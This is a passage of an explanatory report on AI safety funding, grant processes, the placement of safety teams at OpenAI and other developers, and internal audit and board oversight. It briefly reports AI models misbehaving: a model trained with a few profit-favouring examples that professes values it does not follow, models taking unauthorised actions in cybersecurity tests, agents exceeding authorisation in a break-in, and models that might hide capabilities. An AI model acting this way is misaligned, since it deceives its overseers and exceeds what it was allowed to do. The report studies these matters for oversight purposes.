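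AI resilience is a broad category, so funding for it does not necessarily go toward preventing loss of control. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation recalls that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment, and says it now regards alignment as only one part of the problem. Its resilience work also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, all of which may deserve money.

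The foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI, so it can give more if the company does well. Some of the shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away may also fund safety research. Philanthropic funding for this research could then come to depend on the success of the companies whose risks it examines.

### Adding it up

The table lists the main programmes whose funding amounts are known. Figures for 2026 are expected amounts, and some are rough. For example, the Longview figure is double the amount the adviser moved in the first half of the year.

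| Funder | Amount | Period | Purpose | According to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and partners, Alignment Project | £27m | First round, announced February 2026 | Alignment and control of AI systems | UK AISI |
| AISI, Challenge Fund | Up to £200,000 a project | From March 2025 | Safety and security of AI | UK AISI |
| NIST | $55m | Fiscal year 2026 | Measurement, security evaluation, standards | Granted |
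| Coefficient Giving | $400m; $1bn expected | 2025; 2026 | AI safety, broadly defined | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m; $350m expected | 2025; 2026 | Donors' grants for AI safety | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| OpenAI Foundation | None; $250m expected | 2025; 2026 | AI resilience | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m; $100m expected | 2025; 2026 | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
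| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m; $30m expected | 2025; 2026 | Mainly extinction-level risks from AI | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m; $20m expected | 2025; 2026 | Academic safety research | *AI safety funder bulletin* |

With a few smaller funds, the bulletin's figures come to about $550m for 2025 and $1.8bn for 2026. The government rows shouldn't be added to those totals, because that can count the same money twice. Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF both contribute to the Alignment Project, so their grants may be in its £27m as well as in their own accounts. One announcement lists the four Canadian awards as Canadian grants, and another lists them as part of a British-led programme. Donors also give to one another. For example, Coefficient has funded BlueDot Impact, which trains people for safety work and now makes small grants itself. The bulletin's compiler doesn't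 think this double counting changes the overall picture, which is probably right because more than half of the 2026 total comes from one donor.

Anthropic's computing cost about $49m a day in the first half of 2026. All the philanthropic money expected for 2026 would cover five weeks of that cost, and the Alignment Project's first round would cover about 18 hours.

Outside donors expect to spend seven times as much as Anthropic spends on safety staff alone, which is about $240m a year on the earlier guess of $2m a head. The donors' money also has to cover policy work, training and hundreds of small organisations, and the $240m excludes the computing power that Anthropic's safety staff use. Even so, a shortage of money seems unlikely to be the main thing holding back outside research in 2026. Access to models and experienced people look scarcer.

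### One grant, from call to result

Under the Alignment Project's published rules, AISI sets the research agenda. The call for proposals covers two main questions, which are how to stop AI systems from doing things that threaten collective security even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. It also includes a longer list of priority areas, but applicants may propose other work.

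The first round opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. Applicants described their problem in at most 500 words, with a short budget. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five tests for these outlines:

- relevance to the project's aims
- feasibility
- originality
- whether anybody could act on the results
- whether the team and budget are up to the job

An application had to pass all five. The timetable allowed one week for this first sift, and more than 800 applications arrived.

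AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and gave each team a *research sponsor*, an expert who helped improve the proposal over the next few weeks. The sponsor could not sit on the panel that judged that proposal, which was meant to keep the sponsor's enthusiasm from influencing the panel. Each funder in the coalition could then also score the proposals by its own criteria. Sixty projects won funding, so an applicant's chance was about 7% at the start and 60% after the shortlist. The average grant was around £450,000.

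Alignment Project grantees own what they invent but give the project a free worldwide licence to use it. They may not spend the grant on lobbying. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that limits on publication vary by case and by funder, and tells applicants to check before they release results. The project normally pays monthly in arrears, once the team has reported on its milestones. A three-person nonprofit might struggle to cover a month of salaries before it is paid, which a university can do easily.

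Grants can also include cloud computing and credits for using commercial AI models over the internet. This support is useful, but it gives researchers roughly the same access as paying customers. In its guidance, AISI does not promise anyone access to unreleased models or developers' training data.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) presents one of the results. Coefficient Giving also paid for some of the work. The paper examines a technique that developers hope will give models good values. Normally a model first learns from an enormous amount of text, and later learns from examples how an assistant should behave. *Alignment midtraining* adds a stage in between, in which the model trains on documents describing the values it should have. Developers hope those values will carry over to situations that the later examples don't cover.

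The researchers invented a shipping business in which a model had to choose a crew for each voyage, either by following a charter of rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained the model on documents about the charter, totaling 190 million tokens (short pieces of text), and then on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter called for. When they tested it on cases where the two differed, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

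They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit and repeated the exercise. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, though, it endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who checked its values by asking about them would not have noticed the problem.

This is the kind of finding that a public funder should want. It concerns a method that more than one company might rely on, anybody can read it, and no customer would have paid for it. But Baines and colleagues used openly available models with up to 110 billion parameters, and they think it is reasonable to expect that their training methods differ from those at frontier companies. The developer of a leading commercial model could find out whether the problem affects it, but Baines and colleagues could not.

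### Other ways to spend the money

A grant suits research whose result nobody can specify in advance. When the funder knows what it wants, such as a secure testing system by March, a contract gives it more control over the product. AISI says its grants differ from both contracts and unrestricted gifts because they require milestones and reports but let the researcher design the work.

Prizes pay only for success, so the funder risks little. But someone has to define success beforehand, which is difficult for alignment because a model that has learned to hide a fault may pass the same test as one without the fault. Prizes also favour people who can afford to work for a year and win nothing.

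Fellowships fund a person more than a project and are a good way to bring people into a small field. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a pilot for outside researchers, runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Five months is enough to try out a researcher or an idea, but not to study a risk across several generations of models.

Companies that apply to the Alignment Project may receive investment in exchange for shares. This should work for safety products that developers will buy, such as monitoring software. It is a poor way to fund research that exposes problems, such as a paper showing that a popular safeguard fails, because investors need revenue and such research may bring in none.

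Philanthropists can also give individuals small budgets and let them choose which projects to fund, which is called *regranting*. Manifund, an online funding platform, does this and can complete a grant in days. In August 2023, four of its regrantors gave $143,000 to start a research group called Timaeus. The group later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160m from Coefficient Giving, that donor's largest AI safety grant, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*. Manifund gave this example while raising money for the same programme, so it had reason to choose a success, but one success like this could justify many grants that fail.

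Private calls for proposals are sometimes only slightly quicker than public ones. In October 2026 the Astralis Foundation offered about $10m for work on how medium-sized countries could make AI safer. Its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* promises an application that takes less than an hour and a decision within eight weeks. The Alignment Project's timetable allowed eight to ten weeks from the deadline to the decision. The bigger differences are in the paperwork and in how long governments actually take. The ministry announced the Alignment Project's first awards in February 2026, three months after the planned decision date.

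A government laboratory costs more to set up than any of these options, but it can keep a team together for years and handle information that a developer would never send to a university. It is therefore the best candidate to replace some of the work of a safety institution inside a company.

### Could outsiders do the whole job?

Even if a government gave AISI ten times as many staff and every grant applicant unlimited funding, outsiders still couldn't study a model that a developer was using only internally. Buying more credits for last year's commercial model wouldn't give them that access.

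A grant also gives a researcher no authority over the developer. A grant-funded researcher who discovers a dangerous flaw can publish it, tell the developer or call a journalist, but the developer can still launch. Public embarrassment may work quite well when the flaw is easy to demonstrate, but less well when the evidence is a graph that specialists disagree about. An internal body with a veto can block the launch without winning that argument in public.

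Insiders can see the model, but their employer decides what they may publish and whether they keep their job. Outsiders can also study things that no developer has a reason to pay for, such as whether a method used across the industry works at all. OpenAI accepts much of this division of labour. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company thinks developers are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and large amounts of computing power, while independent teams can pursue ideas that fit no company's plans.

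Government laboratories have conflicts of interest too. In July 2026 models took unauthorised actions during AISI's cybersecurity tests, and AISI staff investigated one of those models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). AISI deserves credit for publishing the investigation, but an organisation that examines an accident in its own laboratory isn't independent, even if it has no shares in the company that made the model.

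Outside funding can therefore supply methods, trained people and unwelcome findings. But someone inside the developer still has to apply the methods and findings to the next model and have the power to withhold its release.

### When developers pay their critics

OpenAI's $7.5m for the Alignment Project (the £5.6m above) went to a fund whose researchers may conclude that OpenAI's methods don't work. OpenAI's nonprofit arm also gave money to the Center for AI Safety, an outside research and advocacy group, in 2024 and 2025, according to Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*. Even if a developer censors nobody, researchers who hope for another grant may choose topics that won't annoy the donor. This effect is hard to detect because the papers they avoid are never written.

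OpenAI replies that its money neither creates a new selection process nor influences the existing one. This is fairly convincing for the first round. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* describes a pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed, so most of the selection happened before OpenAI's gift. The reply is less convincing for later rounds, because the rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria. AISI could resolve this concern by barring developers from scoring applications.

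Passing developers' money through a government fund still gives researchers some protection. Researchers deal with AISI and may not know which backer's money pays their salary, and a developer that disliked one paper would have to withdraw from the whole coalition to punish the researchers. The midtraining study is mildly encouraging because a fund whose backers include OpenAI and Anthropic paid for a result that could embarrass any developer using the technique. However, we can't tell from one paper how many others were never written.

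Disclosure is the easiest remedy for conflicts of interest. In its article measuring Open Philanthropy's grants, Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its main funder. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further and lists which of its recommendations would expand the market for its authors' employers, including a firm that sells security tests to AI developers. Such disclosures help readers decide how much to discount the advice, but readers still can't tell how it would have differed without the money. They may also stop reading disclosures if they see too many.

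Excluding developers' money wouldn't remove every conflict of interest, because the field is small. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, won one of the 60 grants. AISI checks for conflicts from the first stage, and LawZero's proposal may well have been among the best. It would be hard to find a qualified judge with no ties to any of the 466 institutions that applied.

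The OpenAI Foundation is a harder case because it funds people directly, not through a government. Granted quotes Catherine Bracy, founder of the campaign group TechEquity, calling it "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". Its defenders can point out that the foundation controls the company, not the reverse. But its AI resilience team works under Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, and its endowment falls if OpenAI does badly, so a researcher with evidence that OpenAI should stop selling its best model would do better to apply to other funders first.

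### Training people for the companies

Developers can also hire away researchers trained with public and charitable money. The Alignment Project usually caps grants at £1m for a whole project, far less than a top OpenAI researcher earns in a year. The data on where trained researchers go to work is poor. Longterm Wiki says that 78% of alumni of MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, work in alignment, but it doesn't separate companies from nonprofits. It also says that more than 40% of Anthropic Fellows get full-time jobs, though Anthropic runs that fellowship and may intend it as a way to recruit.

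A researcher who moves to a developer gains access to the newest models and may do more good there than outside, provided that the company has a safety team worth joining and keeps them on it. Papers already published stay public. OpenAI required recipients of its earlier Superalignment grants to make their results available at the end, and otherwise asked only for a short email every quarter. People also leave developers for government, as AISI's recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did.

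The public loses something when the best outside critic of a company's safety tests becomes an employee who needs permission to publish. With $1.8bn a year, funders could afford to offer higher salaries and longer grants to a few hundred people. They will find it harder to match the other attraction of working at a developer, the chance to study a model before anyone else has seen it.

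## Should safety staff work inside model development or apart from it?

Safety researchers at an AI developer may work in the team that trains the models or in a separate team with its own manager and budget. Researchers in a training team hear about a new method while it is still an idea, can change the training themselves, and learn the model's oddities by working with it every day. But they share a manager and a deadline with the people whose launch they may have to delay. A separate team hears about new methods later and understands the model less well, but it can more easily report a bad result in the week before a launch because the launch is another team's target.

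To prevent harm, someone has to find a flaw and the company has to act on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staff inside development find 80% of serious flaws and persuade the company to fix 40% of those before release, while a separate team finds 50% and gets 70% of those fixed.

- Inside development: 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of serious flaws fixed
- Separate team: 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of serious flaws fixed

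Small changes to these numbers would reverse the order. People who disagree about where to put safety staff often disagree about whether companies fail more at finding problems or at acting on them, and the answer may differ by company.

### OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI pledged to give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but no share of any it acquired later.

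That promise would amount to only 2% of OpenAI's total computing power if the total later grew tenfold. OpenAI also spread it over four years with no public schedule, so an outsider would have struggled to show a breach before 2027. Fortune, citing anonymous sources, reported in May 2024 that the team never got the promised computing power. Leike made a similar complaint publicly when he resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A team that has to ask the rest of the company for computing time is less independent than it looks on the organisation chart.

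Sutskever left that month too. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's criticism of the company's priorities. OpenAI then moved the remaining researchers into its wider research division. Critics saw this as a retreat, but several safety experts told The Information that separating the team might have been a mistake from the start, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them dynamic".

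*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI were still there in August 2024. Kokotajlo had resigned in April and was a critic of the company, and the departures he counted include some from before the merger. He also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. So the research could continue, but no longer in a team dedicated to it.

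OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, by contrast, advised on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported in October 2024 that the team's leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company was also disbanding his team. Its members moved to other departments. Brundage wrote on leaving that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier developer, nor the world was ready for AGI. Work like his is hard to integrate into model development because developers can finish a training run without it.

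OpenAI created another small team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024. It had six or seven members under Joshua Achiam and closed in February 2026, when Achiam became "chief futurist". He resigned in July. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* describes the team as an apparent successor to Superalignment. That description is probably too generous, since the team's main job was to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. Lists of OpenAI's dissolved safety teams differ partly because some journalists include this one.

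In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research more closely. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head, under Glaese. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo, obtained by Wired, in which Chen said that OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety" because it was training models more often and releasing them faster. In a separate statement, he said that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

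This argument is reasonable because if a company releases models every few weeks, a team that starts work only when a model is finished has little time to find problems and even less to get them fixed. The change was also smaller than it might appear. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), Heidecke's work already included model alignment and rule-based reward systems, which score a model's answers against written rules during training.

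Critics of the merger object mainly to the reporting line. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a newsletter commentary, points out that Glaese reports to Chen. A dispute between safety and research staff therefore goes to people responsible for research progress before it reaches the chief executive. These critics see faster releases as a reason to keep safety staff separate, because a faster pace puts more pressure on everyone inside development.

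David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's Safety Systems team in October 2026, described this pressure. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Robinson blamed the company's culture more than its structure, so moving the same people to another department might not have satisfied him.

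### What happened to the Preparedness team?

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework gave the Preparedness team the practical work of research, testing, monitoring and forecasting. OpenAI said the team sent regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group, which judged the evidence in them. A change to the team therefore also affects what evidence the group sees.

The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and divided its work by field among existing teams. OpenAI disputes this account. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

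In its denial, OpenAI mentioned research leaders in three fields (cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement), all reporting to Jain. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

Both sides therefore agree that different people lead the work in different fields. They disagree about whether those people still form a team, which depends partly on what "team" means. It would help to know whether they share a budget and whether anyone below the head of safety works full-time on combining their findings, but the statement didn't cover either point. It also didn't name a successor to Scandinaro.

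Somebody needs to combine the findings because some dangers span more than one field. In the Hugging Face case, agents used hacking skills to do something their developer hadn't authorised, so the problem involved both cybersecurity and control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control as a separate category, but the company's statement doesn't include it among the three fields. Glaese's alignment researchers may well cover it. If so, the division of work between them and the risk leads matters more than whether the Preparedness team still exists in name.

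Accounts of the company's motives differ too. In Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, describes the restructuring as a way to integrate research, safety, security and model development more deeply. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* links it to the company's planned share sale and to Sam Altman's request that staff cut back on "side quests". Both motives could be real. Engadget also reports staff cuts, but The Next Web found that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

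The Next Web criticizes the change but gives a good argument for it. A central risk team can become the place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on". A biologist who works beside the engineers can ask them to change a safeguard the same day.

OpenAI also showed that it could still slow down after the reported change. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold. This counts in OpenAI's favour, but the company had just had an embarrassing break-in and many people were watching. A warning about a less well-known danger, without press attention, would be a harder test of the new structure.

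### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind arrange it

Anthropic has safety researchers close to its models and has asked some of them to look for faults in the others' work. In *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (2024), Evan Hubinger described a new team with a mandate to attack the company's alignment techniques and evaluations and show how they could fail. In 2025 the team reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work, and METR reviewed it from outside the company.

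The stress-testing team had a mandate to criticise but no veto. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether safeguards were adequate. Employees who review a colleague's report also have to keep working with that colleague, which may be why Anthropic wanted METR's opinion too.

Google DeepMind keeps some of its model testing separate from development. Its first technical report on the Gemini models (2023) distinguishes between *development evaluations*, which help to improve a model during training, and *assurance evaluations*, which inform decisions about it. A group outside the model development team runs the assurance evaluations. It keeps the test material secret from the developers and gives them only general findings, so that they can't train the model to pass those particular tests. A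 Responsibility and Safety Council then reviews the results. DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) also describes an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, which works with the other council on the risks of very advanced systems.

If developers can see a model's safety test, even honest ones may gradually fit the model to it. Keeping the questions secret solves this problem, which changing the organisation chart can't do. Google DeepMind's published account gives less detail about what happens when the outside group dislikes the results and the launch team disagrees.

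These documents describe official procedures, and OpenAI's looked orderly too. Journalists have reported much more about OpenAI's reorganisations than about its rivals', so we can't conclude from the public record that the rivals' structures work better.

### NASA after the Columbia accident

Robinson argues in his essay that AI companies should draw on the safety expertise of fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation (summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). Spaceflight offers an unusually well-documented case about where safety staff should sit.

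The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and wanted better pictures of the wing, but managers didn't obtain them. Foam had hit shuttles many times before without causing a disaster, so managers treated it as a maintenance problem. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, which reversed the usual requirement to prove it safe.

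Safety staff attended the important meetings during the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report found that they went along with the analysis and did not challenge it independently. The shuttle programme largely paid for its own safety organisations, which made it harder for them to give independent advice. NASA's central safety office set policy but had no direct authority over the people doing the safety work.

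The board therefore called for an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

But the board also complained that NASA's *system safety engineering*, the study of how a whole system can fail, was separate from mainstream engineering and too weak to influence the shuttle's design. The board wanted some safety engineers to work closely enough with the designers to change the design, and a separate authority to decide whether the shuttle could fly.

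NASA soon had to use its new arrangements. In June 2006 its chief engineer and head of safety recorded a "no-go" for the next launch because they were still worried about foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* flew safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right. The arrangements did require him to make the decision himself, on the record, knowing who disagreed and why.

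Like NASA, frontier developers have launch dates, see warning signs that have not yet led to disaster, and generally pay their safety staff from the same budget as everyone else. But NASA had detailed engineering requirements that a technical authority could refuse to waive. AI developers have few agreed requirements for alignment, and they write their own capability thresholds. An AI version of the authority would have to spend much of its time deciding what the requirements should be.

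The shuttle also changed slowly, so a specialist could leave the programme and still understand it years later. A frontier model may be obsolete in six months, so a separate reviewer loses touch faster. That is a reason to keep some safety staff inside development.

The Columbia case is also only one accident. Investigators tend to find something wrong with an organisation after a disaster, and nobody holds a similar inquiry into organisations that have the same faults but have been lucky.

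### Engineers inside, judges outside

The board's recommendations suggest a mixed design for AI companies. Safety engineers would work in development, where they could find and fix problems, and a separate body would judge whether the model was safe enough to use. With the invented numbers, the engineers would find 80% of serious flaws and the separate body would get 70% of those fixed, so 56% of all serious flaws would be fixed, much more than either group would achieve alone.

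This assumes the judges hear about every flaw. If the engineers pass on only half of what they find, the total falls to 28% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7), which is worse than having only one of the groups. To beat the separate team's 35%, the engineers must pass on at least 63%. Most omissions would probably be innocent. An engineer may leave out a flaw because they expect next week's training to remove it, or a manager may shorten a twelve-page memo to one slide.

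The judges need to see the original test results and talk to the engineers without the engineers' manager present. They should also have a few testers of their own to check a sample of the results. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a version of the mixed design, since it judges evidence that it doesn't gather. If the Preparedness work now belongs to research teams, the group may depend more heavily on evidence from the people it is judging. Management also chooses the group's members, so both the people who gather the evidence and the people who judge it ultimately answer to those who want the launch.

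Pausing by default can protect against some of this. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, an automated alert about a likely serious security breach pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, so nobody has to persuade a reluctant manager that the danger is real. The same rule would be harder to apply to a launch decision, where the evidence takes weeks to interpret and some uncertainty nearly always remains.

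OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Monitoring runs whenever the models do, so the computing power it receives grows as the company uses them more. The unrelated 20% that OpenAI promised Superalignment came from a fixed stock of computing power, and the team had to ask for it.

The mixed design also takes more people. A company with ten safety researchers might put seven in development and leave three to judge all their work on biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Three people can't be experts in all those fields. A small developer would probably do better to keep its researchers together and find a judge outside the company. Internal auditors could at least check that the judges receive complete reports, even where the auditors lack the expertise to assess the science.

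Moving people between the two groups would keep the judges' knowledge up to date. But a judge who expects to return to development next year will be judging a future boss's work, so the company may need to let judges choose where they go next.

### Evidence that a reorganisation weakened safety

Resignations are the easiest evidence for journalists to get, but they are ambiguous. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several departures from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, but quotes a source who considered the wider run of executive exits a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". Dismissals can be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 and, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said the firings were for mishandling sensitive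 information and unrelated to raising concerns. Whatever the reason, losing experienced people still matters if nobody else can do their work.

Counting incidents can also mislead. Suppose staff caught 30 of 50 dangerous actions by a company's agents in the six months before a reorganisation, and 60 of 120 in the six months after. The company could truthfully announce that it had caught twice as many, though the share it caught had fallen from 60% to 50%. Outsiders wouldn't know about the uncaught actions, and the company might not either.

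A company could get round this problem by planting 20 known flaws in models or test results before a reorganisation, and 20 similar ones afterwards, without telling the staff responsible for finding them. It would then record how many flaws the staff found, how many they reported to the judging body, and how many would have delayed a launch. Comparing the results from before and after would show which step had become weaker. A merger might well help staff find more flaws but reduce the number that would have delayed a launch.

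Other measures are cheaper but need more care to interpret:

| Measure | Sign of weakening | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time for testing before a launch | It gets shorter | Staff now test earlier versions of the model |
| Delays that safety staff recommend | There are fewer | Engineers fix more problems during training |
| Recommendations that management accepts | The share falls | Safety staff recommend more than before |
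| Computing power that safety staff receive | It falls as a share of what they request | Their requests have grown |
| Serious problems that outsiders find first | The share rises | More outsiders are looking |

The second and third measures should be considered together. If safety staff stop recommending delays they expect management to reject, management may accept everything they do propose, and the company will look more cautious on paper than before.

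All of this requires figures from before the change, and most of them exist only inside the company. OpenAI described its July merger as a way to give safety staff earlier influence. That claim could be checked against its own records, which should show when safety staff first saw each model, what they asked for, and whether the model changed as a result.

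## How would internal audit and board oversight work?

Management can move safety staff to other teams and choose who judges their evidence, so a check on management has to come from people who don't answer to it. Inside a company, those people usually answer to the board of directors. Banks and most large listed companies have both an internal audit unit and board committees that can act on its findings. Frontier AI developers have been quicker to set up the committees than the audit units.

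### One release, from test to decision

Suppose a developer plans to launch a new model on 1 June. Under the developer's frontier safety framework, a model that solves at least 20 of 40 difficult hacking tasks needs a filter that stops customers from using it for cyberattacks. The developer and the numbers are invented, but the division of work mostly follows Schuett's article on the three lines model.

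A research lead's team runs the test in March, and the model solves 14 tasks. The research lead decides which tests to run and which safeguards to build, and answers to one executive, such as the chief scientist. Schuett advises against splitting this responsibility between two executives because that can dilute it. If a tester thinks the score is misleadingly low, the research lead settles the disagreement. A tester who still disagrees can go to the company's risk staff.

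The risk staff, led by a chief risk officer, then challenge the result. They notice in the full test logs that the model had one attempt at each task and no specialised software. When they repeat the test with ten attempts and better software, the model solves 23 tasks. The research lead replies that few criminals would go to so much trouble. The risk staff advise and challenge the developers but don't run the project, so the chief risk officer can't settle the dispute alone. It goes to the chief executive, who decides on the record that the model has crossed the threshold. If the chief executive had sided with the research lead, the chief risk officer could have taken the matter to the board's risk committee.

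The developers build the filter. It blocks 98% of harmful requests in tests, against a target of 95%, and management is ready to launch.

Internal auditors now check whether the developers and the risk staff did their jobs, without repeating all the tests. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests checks for each phase of a model's life, including verifying cryptographically that the model the company tested is the one it will release. In this case the two don't match, because the developers trained the model for two more weeks in May to make it better at long tasks. As a result, nobody has tested the filter on the version customers will get.

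The head of audit decides what goes into the audit report. Each finding comes with a risk rating, a recommendation, a deadline and a manager responsible for fixing the problem. Management can add a reply, for example that the extra training was too minor to matter, but it can't delete the finding before the board reads it.

A board committee meets on 25 May to review the audit report, the chief risk officer's assessment and management's reply. It asks for a new test of the filter and postpones the launch by two weeks, though it could have accepted the reply. If the chief executive refused to wait, the dispute would go to the full board, which can replace the chief executive.

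The auditors needed to know very little about hacking to find this problem, but they would have had much more trouble noticing that the 40 tasks were a poor guide to what real attackers do.

The timetable is the least realistic part of the example. A sample audit plan in Gomez and colleagues' paper allows 100 days of work for auditing a company's tests of hacking ability, another 100 for its filters and 80 for its response to incidents. Five auditors would need about 11 weeks to do all three, and major releases are roughly 110 days, or 16 weeks, apart, according to the paper. The auditors would have to do most of their long audits between releases and keep a short list of checks, such as comparing model versions, for the final weeks before each one.

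### The case for internal audit

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) is particularly concerned with how little directors may know. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on the executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they want to hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust what the chief risk officer reports about the size of the risks.

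Tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead a board in several ways, and Schuett suggests a task for auditors in each case. The company may not have tested for the capability that matters, so auditors could review how it chooses its tests. The results may not carry over from the laboratory to the real world, so auditors could try to predict later results from early ones. The people who ran the tests may want to launch the model and play down a bad result, so auditors could sit in on discussions of the results. A future model might also hide what it can do, so auditors with the skills could run their own tests for deception. An auditor whose predictions keep failing could tell the board that it shouldn't put much weight on the tests.

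Auditors could also check whether a company follows its own framework. A promised pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to decide that the safeguards are adequate. By attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents, auditors could learn whether anybody had seriously considered that the safeguards might be inadequate. Schuett would also let employees bring concerns to the auditors in confidence, though he acknowledges that this isn't typically part of the job.

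Research in other industries gives modest support to the case for internal audit. Schuett's three lines article cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. It also cites a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing the risk. Auditors are also more familiar with fraud than with deceptive AI models, since their profession has had decades to learn to recognize false accounts.

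Schuett concedes that internal audit can slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods. Fixing them and repeating the assessment could have added weeks or months. He answers that rushed launches are expensive too, citing the $100bn in market value that Alphabet lost after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example gives his argument limited support, because investors could see Bard's mistakes at once, whereas the dangers that safety auditors look for may take years to appear or never appear. A company therefore can't count on recovering the cost of a delay.

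Schuett also concedes that senior management can capture the auditors. Even if an audit unit formally reports to the board, executives may influence it by being slow to provide documents, for instance, or by letting an auditor know that a good job is opening up in product management. He proposes adding outside auditors and testers, who are harder to influence in this way.

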